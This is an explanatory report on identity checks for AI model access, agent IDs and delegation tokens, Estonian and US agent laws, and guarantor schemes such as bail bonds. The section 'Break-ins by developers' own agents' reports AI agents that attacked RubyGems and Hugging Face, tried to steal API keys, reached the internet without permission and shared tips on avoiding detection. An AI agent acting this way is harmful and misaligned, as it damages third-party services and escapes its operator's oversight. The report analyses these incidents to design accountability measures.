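### What a 95 per cent success rate means

Suppose a million people apply for access to a model and 1,000 of them are hostile. An identity check stops 95 per cent of the hostile applicants and wrongly refuses 2 per cent of the others. At these invented rates, the check would stop 950 hostile applicants but wrongly refuse 19,980 other people, so a check that sounds accurate can still make many mistakes.

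The check stops 950 hostile applicants and lets in 50. It also refuses

999,000 × 0.02 = 19,980

honest people. Of the 20,930 refusals, only 950 are hostile, or about 4.5 per cent. A provider that treated every refusal as evidence of bad intent would be wrong more than 95 per cent of the time.

The 50 hostile applicants who get in are also an underestimate if people can try again. An attacker with a 5 per cent chance each time, who makes 20 independent attempts, gets in at least once with a probability of

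1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or 64 per cent. In practice the attempts are not independent. A provider may recognise a face or a computer from an earlier attempt, which lowers the attacker's chances, while an attacker who learns from each failure raises them.

If 5 per cent of fraudulent attempts succeed, opening 24,000 accounts for a campaign on the scale of February's would take about 480,000 attempts, and a provider should notice that many failures. If attackers instead buy identities from real people who take the check themselves and pass 98 per cent of the time, as honest applicants do in this example, 24,000 accounts would take only about 24,500 attempts. The 95 per cent detection rate also applies only to the mix of frauds in the test that produced it, and organised attackers will choose the type of fraud the check catches least often.

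Suppose a stricter check stops 99 per cent of hostile applicants but wrongly refuses 5 per cent of honest ones. It would keep out 40 more attackers and turn away about 30,000 more honest people, roughly 750 for each extra attacker stopped. That would be hard to justify for an ordinary chatbot, though perhaps not for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Checking fewer people usually makes more sense. If the provider picks out 10,000 suspicious accounts that include all 1,000 hostile ones, the original check stops the same 950 attackers but refuses only 180 honest users, so about 84 per cent of the accounts it refuses are hostile. This depends on how well the provider picks out suspicious accounts, because any hostile account it misses is never checked. Anthropic takes this approach by asking for identification when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country.

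### Which remedies work against which frauds

Liveness tests, such as a selfie video of the applicant moving, are meant to show that a real person is in front of the camera. They work against invented faces if the test can recognise them, and against a thief with a stolen passport if the provider also compares the face with the photograph. They do very little about people who lend or sell their identities, because an account merchant can hire real people to take the test. The operators of a dating-app fraud described in Anthropic's September report used a similar method. They had Claude play thousands of invented people, but hired real ones for the live video calls that Claude could not make.

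Device binding ties an account to a particular phone, or to a security key like the one OpenAI requires of individual Daybreak members. It helps against stolen passwords but not against a reseller, who can keep the approved device and forward other people's requests through it.

Fraudsters often reuse the same faces, payment cards and computers at several companies, and providers can catch them by sharing signs of fraud. This works against stolen, invented and bought identities if the fraudster has used them before. Sharing has already helped Anthropic attribute some of the February campaigns, and the US agencies want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see. But mistakes can spread too. If a thief misuses someone's passport at one provider, the victim could lose access at all of them.

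Monitoring how customers use an account is the most promising remedy for borrowed and bought identities, because it does not depend on who took the identity check. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs from the agencies' advisory, including use around the clock without normal pauses and groups of accounts that behave alike. Monitoring also has to compare accounts with one another. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign averaged about 860 exchanges a day from each of some 3,500 accounts, which should stand out, but Moonshot's forwarded requests averaged fewer than six a day from each of 5,380 accounts, about what a casual user might send. Some of those accounts probably carried other traffic, but Anthropic would still have had to compare many of them to see the pattern.

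The agencies also suggest that providers quietly give suspected copiers worse answers or move them to a weaker model. This makes copying less worthwhile without alerting the copiers, who might open new accounts if they knew. It could harm a wrongly suspected customer more than a refusal would, because the customer cannot appeal a decision they don't know about and may rely on the bad answers.

Repeat checks address accounts that change hands after verification. If the provider asks for another selfie, someone who has bought the account will fail unless the original owner is still willing to help. For a company, the provider can ask again who owns it. Repetition also adds to the mistakes. If each check wrongly refuses 2 per cent of honest users and the errors are independent, four checks a year would refuse

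1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.08,

or about 8 per cent of them at least once. It is better to repeat the check when monitoring gives a reason to, such as a sudden change in how someone uses an account.

None of these remedies would have kept Claude's answers from SenseTime, another of the seven developers. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those people had reached Claude through apps and routing services that kept copies of the conversations, and some may have identified themselves truthfully.

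## Linking an AI agent to a responsible person

A developer that monitors its accounts may notice when a stranger is using one, but the shop, bank or website that an AI agent visits sees only the agent's requests and often cannot tell whether a person or a program sent them. Researchers have designed ways for a website to learn whom an agent is acting for, and politicians in Estonia and the United States have proposed laws on the same problem.

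For now, some agents use their owner's login. ERR News mentions an Estonian e-resident, a foreigner with an Estonian digital identity, who has Claude deal with the tax authority and manage his bank accounts while he occasionally types in a security code. The bank's records presumably show that he did everything himself. *AI Identity* connects this problem to OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give one online service access to their data in another. OAuth 2.0 was designed for human users, and if a company applies it to agents unchanged, the agent either reuses the person's login or gets a credential that allows much more access than the task requires.

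Newer agent protocols do not solve the problem of linking an agent to a responsible person. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and Agent-to-Agent connects them to each other, but *AIP* (2026) points out that both define how agents communicate without establishing who they are. In Agent-to-Agent, each agent presents a card describing itself, and nobody has to verify the description.

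### An identifier for each agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one running agent with its own user and history. The ID would work like an aircraft's tail number, which links a single Boeing 747 to its own maintenance and incident history. The model's name is not enough, because two copies of a model can behave very differently if an attacker has hijacked one of them.

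The ID would contain a code for the system, a code for the instance and some information about the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest including the system's documentation, a record of past incidents and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created. Suppose a fraudster starts an agent, which then starts 20 others to make scam phone calls. If the telephone company records each calling agent's ID, the police can follow the links from any of the 20 back to the original agent. The company that runs the original agent can then tell the police which customer it belongs to, though they may need a warrant first.

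An ID that anyone could copy would be worse than none, because a criminal could use it to frame an innocent person. An attacker might alter a genuine ID on its way to the website, but encrypted connections protect against this. An attacker might also invent an ID in a reputable company's name. A digital signature protects against that, because the issuer makes it with a secret key and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Finally, an attacker might attach someone else's genuine ID to their own agent. To prevent this, the issuer also has to tie the ID to the particular messages that the agent sends. The website must still decide whether to trust the issuer, because a valid signature doesn't show that the issuer is trustworthy.

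Chan and colleagues recommend trying IDs mainly where agents can do a lot of damage, such as when they make large payments or interact with people. They would still let agents without an ID use services, perhaps at a slower rate.

### Buying a flight

A website can use an identifier to recognize an agent, but not to learn what the agent's user has allowed it to do. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) add this information by extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard that lets people log in to one site with an account from another.

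Suppose Marta wants an agent to book her a flight to Lisbon on 3 March for at most €400. She could give the agent her card number and tell it to stay within the budget, but the limit would depend on the agent's reliability, and a malicious web page might trick it. Under South and colleagues' scheme, she first logs in to an identity provider, the company that confirms to other sites who she is. She registers the agent there, or its supplier does so for her in the background.

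The scheme uses three digital documents, called tokens. One is the same token that identifies Marta in an ordinary login. Another identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and limitations. Marta signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and allows the agent to buy one ticket for a 3 March flight from Tallinn to Lisbon, for up to €400, before midnight tonight. It can also give the airline an address for checking whether she has withdrawn the permission and another for recording what the agent does.

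Marta can describe what she wants in an ordinary sentence, have a language model turn it into precise rules for the token, and check the result. South and colleagues consider plain-language limits too ambiguous to enforce on their own, since a phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different settings. With a precise rule, ordinary software can refuse a €450 ticket even if someone has tricked the agent into ordering it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a similar approval step. The user reads a plain-language version of the permission, for example on a phone, and signs it with a passkey, a login secret that the device stores and the user typically unlocks with a fingerprint or PIN.

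The agent finds a ticket for €380 and presents the tokens to the airline. The airline checks that the identity tokens are genuine, that Marta's signature is valid, that the permission has not expired and that she has not withdrawn it. It also checks that the ticket is within the limits she set. If all the checks pass, it accepts the order.

Payment protocols add further protection. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses a hash, a short code calculated from a text, to tie the user's signed approval to the contents of the transaction. Changing the text changes the code, so an approval for €380 does not match a bill for €480. The protocol also returns a receipt. Visa's protocol identifies agents to merchants, and one from OpenAI and Stripe standardises the checkout.

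An agent could still break the limit by placing two orders at the same moment. If it orders a €380 ticket from each of two airlines, both see a purchase below €400, but Marta pays €760. *Provable Authority* proposes reserving part of the limit before an order goes through. Once one airline's order has reserved €380, only

€400 − €380 = €20

is left, so the other order fails. The resulting approval works only once, so nobody can reuse it to buy another ticket.

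Suppose instead that Marta changes her mind at 10:00, while the agent is still comparing fares. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that withdrawing permission should cancel the agent's credentials and stop any actions in progress, but leave the user's own account open. How quickly the agent is stopped depends partly on the airline. If the agent has a pass that lasts until 10:10 and the airline checks only the expiry time, the agent can still buy a ticket at 10:09. If the airline checks with the identity provider before every purchase, it can refuse immediately, but the provider then learns where Marta's agent shops. South and colleagues discuss credentials that reveal only the facts a site needs, which would reduce this privacy problem, but companies would have to do more work to make withdrawal reliable on a large scale.

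The log is useful in a dispute. If Marta denies ordering the ticket, the airline can produce the permission she signed and a record of which agent used it.

### What a valid signature leaves open

The signature proves only that someone who controlled Marta's account approved the purchase. South and colleagues would allow the account to be anything from an email address to a stronger digital identity, and an email address may not lead to a real person. Someone could also sign with a bought identity, as resellers already use bought accounts to provide access to Claude. Chan and colleagues expect some people to lend their IDs or pass on what their agents buy, much as an adult might buy alcohol for a teenager.

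The link to a person can also get lost when agents give work to other agents. Marta's agent might ask a specialist agent to find a hotel, and that agent might use a third one to make the booking. *Agent Authenticator* would allow this only if the original permission did, and only for a narrower task. But *AI Identity* reported in April 2026 that no commercially ready standard let every service in such a chain trace the permission back to the person, so the hotel might know only which agent had contacted it.

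People who run agents on their own computers have no outside company to issue IDs for them. Chan and colleagues suggest an automatic service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. Such a service would keep hobbyists from losing access to sites that require IDs. However, Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, so an equally simple service for agents might issue a valid ID without identifying who is responsible for the agent.

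### Estonia's agent code

In June 2026 Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, announced a plan to give AI agents digital identities. ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) reports that people would be able to limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document or spending up to a set amount. This is fairly close to South and colleagues' design.

The bill that followed is more modest. It would let people register a code for an AI agent in a central database showing whom the agent was acting for. The agent would not get its own identity, and ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes* reports that the person would remain responsible for its actions. Registration would be voluntary, and the bill would place no obligations on websites or other services. The government originally planned to include companies and let each person register several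 agents, but it limited the bill to private individuals with one agent each. Someone with two agents would have to leave one unregistered or use the same code for both, in which case a bank could not tell them apart.

The bill had a 12-day consultation period, according to *Vahtras tahab AI-agentide eelnõuga kiiresti edasi liikuda, kriitikud tõmbavad pidurit* (2026) in the business newspaper Äripäev. No ministry approved it by the deadline. Lawyers, the Competition Authority and the Data Protection Inspectorate criticised it, and the industry association ITL said it was not clear enough who would be responsible if an agent submitted data on a business owner's behalf. Cybernetica, which helped build Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of objections and called the bill dangerous in its current form.

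In an ERR interview, *Cybernetica arendusjuht*, Cybernetica's development manager Arne Ansper describes the security problem with letting an agent log in with its owner's ID card. Suppose Marta's card opens both her own account, which has full powers, and a limited account meant for her agent. When the agent logs in with the card, the system cannot determine which account it should get, so the agent can choose the more powerful one. Ansper expects an agent to abuse this sooner or later. The limited account therefore needs its own login method, and a person who runs 100 agents with different tasks needs 100 separate login methods. Each must be as secure as the national ID card. If Marta gave all her powers to an agent with a weaker login, an attacker could gain access to her affairs without breaking the card's security.

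Ansper also doubts that Estonia needs a register. Banks and government agencies could themselves create limited accounts for agents. Much of the technology for the European digital identity wallet, an app for holding official credentials, could be useful here.

The minister responsible, Liina Vahtras, replies that a technical group is already at work and that passing the law first will prevent delays later. If the group finds that agents cannot have their own login and signature, she says, the law will go unused and harm no one. This is a fair answer to the claim that the register itself is dangerous, since a code does not open any accounts. It is a less convincing reason to create the register now, because the eventual technical solution might not need one.

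The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November 2026 as an amendment to the Public Information Act, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026). The Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, must still pass the bill and does not appear to have voted on it.

### Senator Warner's draft

Estonia's bill would make agents easier to recognise without requiring anyone to admit them. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Warner released as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026, would require online platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers to let people use certain agents of their choice on fair terms. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, describes it as a consumer-protection measure that the Federal Trade Commission would administer.

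A user would have to authorise the agent expressly, and the agent's powers would have to be documented, limited and revocable. If Marta lived in the United States, she could then send an independent agent to shop on Amazon. If she used Amazon's Alexa instead, the company would have to ensure that Alexa acted in her interests.

The draft therefore links each of these agents to the user who authorised it. The federal registry of trusted agents that CBS News describes could also help platforms decide which agents to admit, but the government would need a standard of trustworthiness. Vetting the agent's provider would not be enough to identify a dangerous user. Northmoor, the fictional hospital hacker, could use a reputable company's agent and mislead it about the work.

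Goodman thinks Warner probably released a discussion draft because some of what the law would need does not exist yet. For example, agents would need a way to learn a consumer's particular interests, and consumers would need a way to understand what their agents were doing.

Both proposals mainly help people who want a website to know that an agent is acting for them. Someone planning a crime would not sign up for Estonia's voluntary register. Under Warner's draft, a platform might turn away unknown agents, but a criminal could still instruct an agent to behave like a human visitor.

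### Break-ins by developers' own agents

Another reason for caution, according to Ansper, is that even AI companies have lost control of their agents. The 2026 break-ins are a hard case for agent IDs because the agents came from a well-known company that apparently had not told them to attack anyone.

RubyGems is a public library of reusable code packages for the programming language Ruby. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) dates the first suspicious package to 5 May and the main attack to 11 and 12 May, when agents submitted more than 2,000 packages. RubyGems stopped all new registrations for four days. Five more packages followed in late May and another 83 on 18 June.

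The agents put instructions in the packages that made another site, RubyDoc.info, run their code when it automatically built documentation. They used its servers to fetch documents from British local government websites that anyone could have downloaded normally. They also tried to steal RubyGems users' API keys through a security flaw that RubyGems did not discover until July. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* reports that the RubyGems team found no evidence that anyone had successfully exploited the flaw, but nobody can entirely rule it out.

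Kitts and colleagues publicly identified OpenAI as the source on 11 September, 123 days after the main attack began. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, and 15 listed it as their author. Anyone could have typed these labels, so they are weak evidence on their own. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, is more persuaded by similarities to an earlier case. In that case, agents that OpenAI acknowledged as its own had used a German programmers' wiki as a message board. The agents on both sites sought similar files and retrieved them in similar ways.

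OpenAI then confirmed part of the account. It said its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet for "benign tasks" and retrieve public information, and that it was still investigating, according to a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. This largely settles whose agents they were, but not whether they obtained any keys, and a benign task does not make the attempt to steal them harmless. Kitts and colleagues understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible, so RubyGems seems to have learned this from outside researchers, about four months late.

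Tracing was much faster at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026, and Fortune's reporting that month, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's role was public by 22 July, when Willison wrote about it, so Hugging Face knew the source within about nine days of the attack's end. OpenAI has accepted responsibility and, as quoted by Dickinson Wright, described the attack as the most severe activity of this kind it had identified from its models.

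ERR News reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that some 1,200 agents had collaborated and about 700 had taken part in the attack. The agent that created their message board called itself PHASEONE10841. Other agents could recognise it by this name, but Hugging Face would not have been able to tell from the name which company was running it.

Dickinson Wright also lists an Australian government website containing health information among the targets of such agents. The firm's brief description does not establish when the intrusion happened, or when the operator identified its agents or told the Australian government. The case adds to the evidence that agents have attacked public services, but without these dates it cannot be used to measure how much time an agent ID would have saved.

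### Would agent IDs have helped?

The RubyGems incident is the strongest example in favor of IDs. If every package had carried a signed ID from OpenAI, the RubyGems team could have checked the signature on 12 May and contacted the company that day. OpenAI might then have stopped the agents before they returned in late May and June. The company would also have had a warning two months before the attack on Hugging Face, though it might still have failed to prevent it.

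Willison suggests that OpenAI said nothing about the attack on RubyGems either because it still couldn't find the attack in its own records, or because it knew and decided not to tell the victim. Agent IDs would help in both cases, because OpenAI could search its logs for them and RubyGems would not have to wait for OpenAI to come forward. At Hugging Face, agent IDs could have saved about a week, which still matters when hundreds of agents are attacking a company and its staff need to know whom to call.

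A customer check would have been much less useful. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so it had no outside customer to check. If RubyGems or Hugging Face had required companies to prove their identity, OpenAI would have passed easily, and nobody could have predicted from its company records that its agents would break in.

The agents might also not have presented their IDs. ERR News reported that agents on the German wiki exchanged tips on avoiding detection, and an agent trying to avoid a restriction might leave out its ID if it can. The many "oai" labels suggest that other agents were not trying to hide, so a signed ID that the system attached by default might have stayed in place in the RubyGems case.

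OpenAI could make the ID harder to avoid by attaching it outside the agent's control, for example by sending all its agents' internet traffic through a gateway that signs each request. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not supposed to have internet access at all, and agents that found another route OpenAI had not anticipated might bypass the gateway too.

RubyGems could instead reject packages without a valid ID. *Agent Authenticator* suggests requiring human approval before an agent publishes a package. If someone needed ten seconds to examine and approve each one, 2,000 packages would take

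2,000 × 10 = 20,000 seconds,

or about five and a half hours. OpenAI's staff would probably have noticed. A less attentive person might approve everything without reading it, which South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue".

This requirement would work only if it also applied to uploads that claimed to come from people, because an agent could otherwise pose as a human programmer. Kitts and colleagues found that the agents had bypassed RubyGems' email confirmation to create many accounts, so merely requiring uploaders to declare that they were human would not have stopped them. A strong identity check on everyone would burden volunteers who maintain free software and might not want to identify themselves. Limiting how much a new account can publish would be less intrusive. With a limit of five packages a day, publishing 2,000 packages in two days would have required 200 accounts, but agents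 that could create accounts in bulk might have managed that.

An ID requirement would not stop an agent that gets in through a security flaw. The agents at RubyGems also tried to steal other users' keys, which could have let them publish under those users' names. Keeping each agent's signing key in hardware, as is done with individual Daybreak members' login secrets, would make this kind of theft harder. If an authorised agent misused its own key, investigators would at least know whose agent it was.

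### The Hawley–Murphy bill

The AI AGENT Act concerns agents' duties to their users, while the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, concerns harm to everyone else. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the second bill would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, to people who knowingly operate an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage.

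Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place for an agent they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop operators and developers that commit or attempt hacking offences.

In the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, the operator and developer were the same company. The bill would make it harder for such a company to avoid responsibility by arguing that nobody told the agents to attack. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could hardly claim it had no reason to know what its agents could do. For the RubyGems incident two months earlier, a court might have had to examine OpenAI's internal tests to decide what the company knew. The court would also have to decide which safeguards were reasonable, and an agent ID might eventually count as one.

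It is harder to determine when an ordinary user would be liable. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley says that users should answer for deploying agents recklessly. Marta would presumably not be reckless if she authorised a €400 purchase and her agent unexpectedly attacked the airline. She might be if she had seen the agent break into another site the day before and used it again. In either case, a signed delegation would be useful evidence of what she had allowed.

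In the earlier formula for deterrence, the bill would increase the penalty and the chance that a traced act is punished, but it would not directly improve the chance of tracing the act. It could give a developer a reason to avoid agent IDs, because a signed ID would help prosecutors prove that the developer's agent was responsible. Congress could counter this by requiring IDs for high-risk uses or by making a developer's failure to use them count against the developer in court.

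A duty to report incidents would help more directly when a developer finds an attack before its victim does. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, said that agents often work too fast, and do too much, for people to supervise in detail. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that several senators supported Painter's call for more public reporting, but the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Public reports might come too late for a victim that needs to replace stolen keys, so a law would also have to require the developer to tell the victim promptly.

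## Guarantors in bail, lending and student visas

A signed permission can show who is responsible for an AI agent, but that person may have no money or may live beyond the reach of the courts. A guarantor can help in two ways. The guarantor may know something about the applicant that the provider doesn't, and may refuse to sign for someone unreliable, which economists call screening. Once the applicant has access, the guarantor may remind, help, watch or threaten them, which economists call enforcement.

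A provider that uses a guarantor to screen applicants needs someone who already knows the applicant, and it could release the guarantor once the applicant has a good record. For enforcement, the guarantor needs influence over the applicant, and the provider has to keep the guarantor's stake in place for as long as the access lasts.

### How a bail bond works

In the United States, a court may release a defendant before trial if he puts up bail, a sum of money he loses if he fails to return to court. Suppose a judge sets bail at $20,000 for Daniel, a fictional defendant who cannot pay it. He can instead pay a smaller fee to a bail bondsman, who acts as his guarantor by promising to pay the court the $20,000 if Daniel doesn't appear.

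Daniel never gets the fee back, so critics, including a Supreme Court justice, have argued that a bond removes his financial reason to return. Helland and Tabarrok (2004), in *The Fugitive*, reply that dealers have other ways to create one. If Daniel flees, he owes the dealer the whole $20,000. He may be unable to pay, so the dealer also asks for collateral and for a relative to co-sign. If his mother has pledged her house, she has a strong reason to get him to court. The dealer may also remind both of them of the court date and make Daniel check in regularly.

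The dealer also prepares in case Daniel runs. A typical application form asks about his employer, his car, his parents and his children's schools. If he misses his court date, the dealer usually has 90 to 180 days to bring him back before losing the money. Dealers and the bounty hunters they hire can enter his home without a warrant and take him across state lines without extradition. Dealers report that 95 per cent of their clients must appear in court for the business to break even.

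### Do bonds bring defendants back?

Helland and Tabarrok compared bonds with other kinds of release, using a sample of felony cases from large US counties between 1988 and 1996. Seventeen per cent of the 9,198 defendants with bonds missed at least one court date, compared with 26 per cent of the 20,944 whom judges released on only a promise to return. Other defendants paid the full bail in cash, or left a deposit of up to about 10 per cent with the court and got most or all of it back if they appeared.

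The raw figures could mislead, because judges don't choose the kind of release at random. They tend to let people go on a promise when the charge is minor, and someone facing a driving charge may be more likely to forget a court date than a murder suspect. Helland and Tabarrok therefore estimated how likely each defendant was to get each kind of release, given the charge, criminal record, earlier missed court dates, age, sex, county and year. They then paired each defendant who had a bond with one who had nearly the same estimated chance of getting a bond but got another kind of release. If the pairs are alike, any difference in how they behave comes from the bond.

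| Alternative to a bond | Effect of the bond on missing court | Effect of the bond on staying at large for a year, among those who missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to return | 7.3 percentage points lower | 17 points lower |
| Deposit with the court | 3.9 points lower | 15.5 points lower |
| Full bail in cash | No significant difference | 25.6 points lower |

Defendants who risked their own cash appeared in court about as reliably as those with a guarantor. The guarantor made much more difference after a defendant had fled, because the bond dealer had money at stake in the search, while the police had thousands of other warrants to serve. In the unmatched figures, about 83 of every 1,000 defendants released on a promise to appear were still missing a year later, compared with about 36 of every 1,000 with bonds.

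Matching can account only for what the records contain. If a dealer meets Daniel, notices something that is not in his file and turns him away, some of the apparent effect of bonds is really screening. Helland and Tabarrok tested for this by looking at arrests for new crimes. If dealers had been picking safer clients, those clients should have been arrested less often than their matches. The difference between them and defendants released on a promise was only 0.7 percentage points and not statistically significant.

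They also looked at people whom judges had released on a promise and police then rearrested. Of the 191 released on a promise again, 8 per cent became fugitives in the first case, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of the 134 released on a bond the second time. The difference is large, but it amounts to about 15 people against two, and judges and dealers again influenced who got a bond. Overall, the evidence that dealers are good at recovering fugitives is fairly strong. It is less clear how much they contribute by choosing clients well, and some of their effect on missed court dates may come from reminders, which a court could send without a guarantor.

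The arrest figures are also consistent with bail bond dealers working hard to prevent the one breach they pay for, a missed court date, and doing little about others. A dealer does not usually lose the bond if a defendant robs someone while awaiting trial, as long as the defendant comes to court. Helland and Tabarrok's test cannot prove that dealers do little to prevent new crimes, because they assumed that bonds have no effect on them.

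### Defendants with nobody to sign

This comparison covers only people who got out of jail. A defendant who can't afford the dealer's fee, or whose relatives have nothing to pledge, may stay in jail for months without being convicted. Judges sometimes set bail higher than they expect the defendant to be able to meet. Concern about the burden on poor people grew from the 1960s, and by 2004 Illinois, Kentucky, Oregon and Wisconsin had banned commercial bail. Helland and Tabarrok estimate that defendants released on a promise to appear in those states missed court about 8 percentage points more often than similar defendants released on bonds in other states. They don't claim to know how many missed court dates would justify jailing an innocent person.

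*Asymmetric Subsidies and Bail Crisis*, an article in the University of Chicago's law review, attributes the problem to public funding. The government pays nearly the full cost of jail, the most restrictive option, but leaves bail to defendants who have money or whose friends and relatives will pay. This suggests that the government could pay the dealer's fee for poor defendants. The dealer would still lose the $20,000 if Daniel fled, so would still have a reason to look for him. But a subsidy would not give the mother a house, and dealers might refuse clients without a co-signer.

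Guarantors are not always harsher than officials. Helland and Tabarrok cite Ian Ayres and Joel Waldfogel's study of bail in New Haven, Connecticut, in 1990, which found that judges set higher bail for minority defendants than for white ones, while bond dealers charged minority defendants lower rates. Helland and Tabarrok infer that judges demanded more from minority defendants than their risk of flight warranted, and that competition led dealers to correct for this.

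### Changing the reward after the referral

A bond dealer both chooses clients and pursues them, so researchers can't cleanly separate screening from enforcement using bail records. In *Referrals*, Bryan, Karlan and Zinman (2015) designed an experiment that could separate the two. They ran it with Opportunity Finance South Africa, which lent an average of about $400, typically for nine months, to people with steady salaried jobs.

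Between February 2008 and July 2009, the lender gave each new borrower a card to pass on to a friend, with the chance to earn a referral bonus of 100 rand (about $12). It randomly promised some referrers the bonus if it approved the friend's loan, and others the bonus only if the friend repaid on time. The second group had a reason both to choose a reliable friend and to press that friend to repay, so comparing the two groups alone would not have separated these effects.

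The lender therefore phoned the referrers after approving their friends' loans and changed the bonus terms for half of them. Some who had been promised a bonus for approval learned they could earn a second 100 rand if the friend repaid. Some who had been promised a bonus for repayment got the money at once, whether or not the friend went on to repay.

Suppose Thandi and Lwazi each choose a friend when their bonus depends only on the loan being approved. The lender then offers Thandi, but not Lwazi, an extra bonus if the friend repays. Thandi did not know about the extra bonus when she chose, so if friends of people like her repay more often, the difference measures enforcement, meaning what those people did after choosing. Zanele chooses a friend expecting a bonus only if the friend repays, but the lender pays her early. Neither she nor Lwazi now gains from pressing a friend to repay, so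 any difference in repayment between friends of people like them measures screening, meaning whom they chose.

The lender handed out 4,408 cards. Borrowers used them to refer 430 people, and the lender approved 245 of these for loans. The effect of enforcement was large. Among referrers in Lwazi's position, the lender wrote off 15.5 per cent of the friends' loans, compared with 4.7 per cent among those in Thandi's. Across all four groups, a reward for repayment after the loan began cut write-offs by about 10 percentage points. It also reduced the share of the loan still unpaid at the end by about 13 percentage points, which on an average loan of 3,500 rand comes to

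0.129 × 3,500 ≈ 450 rand,

well above the 100-rand bonus. The lender kept the repayment bonus after the experiment.

Bryan and colleagues found no sign that screening worked. Friends chosen by people who expected a reward for repayment had a write-off rate about 4 percentage points higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. With so few loans, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 4 points fewer write-offs and 12 points more. These referrers seem to have tried to choose well, since they named fewer relatives and more colleagues and fellow churchgoers. But the lender already had credit scores from South Africa's well-functioning credit bureaus, and the referrers may have known little about their friends that the lender didn't.

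The referrers were not full guarantors, because they risked losing a bonus but did not owe the debt. The $12 bonus had a surprisingly large effect, and the personal relationship probably explains much of this. The experiment does not show whether referrers like Thandi sent reminders, lent money or threatened their friends. Bryan and colleagues do not claim that the scheme left people better off overall, because the pressure may have been excessive.

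### British universities as visa sponsors

A British university needs a government licence to teach students on student visas. It sponsors each student by issuing an electronic confirmation of their place, which they use to apply for a visa. In effect, the university vouches that the student is genuine, and it can lose its licence if too many of the students it sponsors turn out badly.

UK Visas and Immigration (UKVI), the part of the Home Office that handles visas, assesses every sponsor once a year. UKVI's *Student sponsor compliance (accessible)* (2026) sets stricter thresholds for assessments that universities apply for from 1 June 2026. To meet them, a university must have fewer than 5 per cent of its sponsored visa applications refused, down from 10 per cent. At least 95 per cent of students who get a visa must enrol, up from 90 per cent. At least 85 per cent must finish their course,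 rising to 90 per cent in June 2027.

A university would not normally lose its licence the first time its refusal rate goes above 5 per cent, although news reports often say it could. A university that misses one threshold gets a red rating and an improvement plan of at least 12 months. UKVI also cuts the number of students the university can sponsor by at least 10 per cent and gives it a final warning that lasts for its next five assessments. If the university gets another red rating during that period, or misses two thresholds in the same year, UKVI will normally move to revoke its licence. A refusal rate of at least 4 but below 5 per cent leads to an amber rating, which stops the university from expanding its intake. UKVI can be lenient with small sponsors and in the first assessment under the new rules.

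These measures combine screening and enforcement. A university can influence whether students finish their courses, because it teaches them and can follow up when they stop attending. It can do little more than predict a visa refusal, because an official decides before the student arrives. Times Higher Education's *Students miss January intakes amid visa delays ahead of new rules* reports that universities complain of having little control over refusals and little information about them. Some refusals also seem to be mistakes. Ehigiator (2026), in *UK Universities Withdraw Admission Offers to Nigerians, Others over Visa Crackdown*, quotes a senior manager at the University of East Anglia who says an interviewer rejected an applicant for not knowing where they would be studying, apparently because the interviewer didn't realise that the university was in Norwich.

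### Avoiding whole nationalities

Refusal rates differ greatly between countries. In early 2026, officials refused 1 per cent of applicants from China and the United States, 7 per cent from India, 21 per cent from Nigeria and 39 per cent from Pakistan, according to Times Higher Education's *UK student visa refusal rates rise amid falling applicant numbers*. Suppose a university sponsors 1,000 applicants. Of these, 100 are from Pakistan and the other 900 face an average refusal rate of 2 per cent. Officials refuse 39 of the Pakistani applicants and 18 of the others, so the university's rate is

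(39 + 18) ÷ 1,000 = 5.7 per cent,

and it gets a red rating. If it stops recruiting in Pakistan, its rate falls to 2 per cent and it gets a green one. It also turns away 61 people who would have received visas. It can do this without learning anything about any of them.

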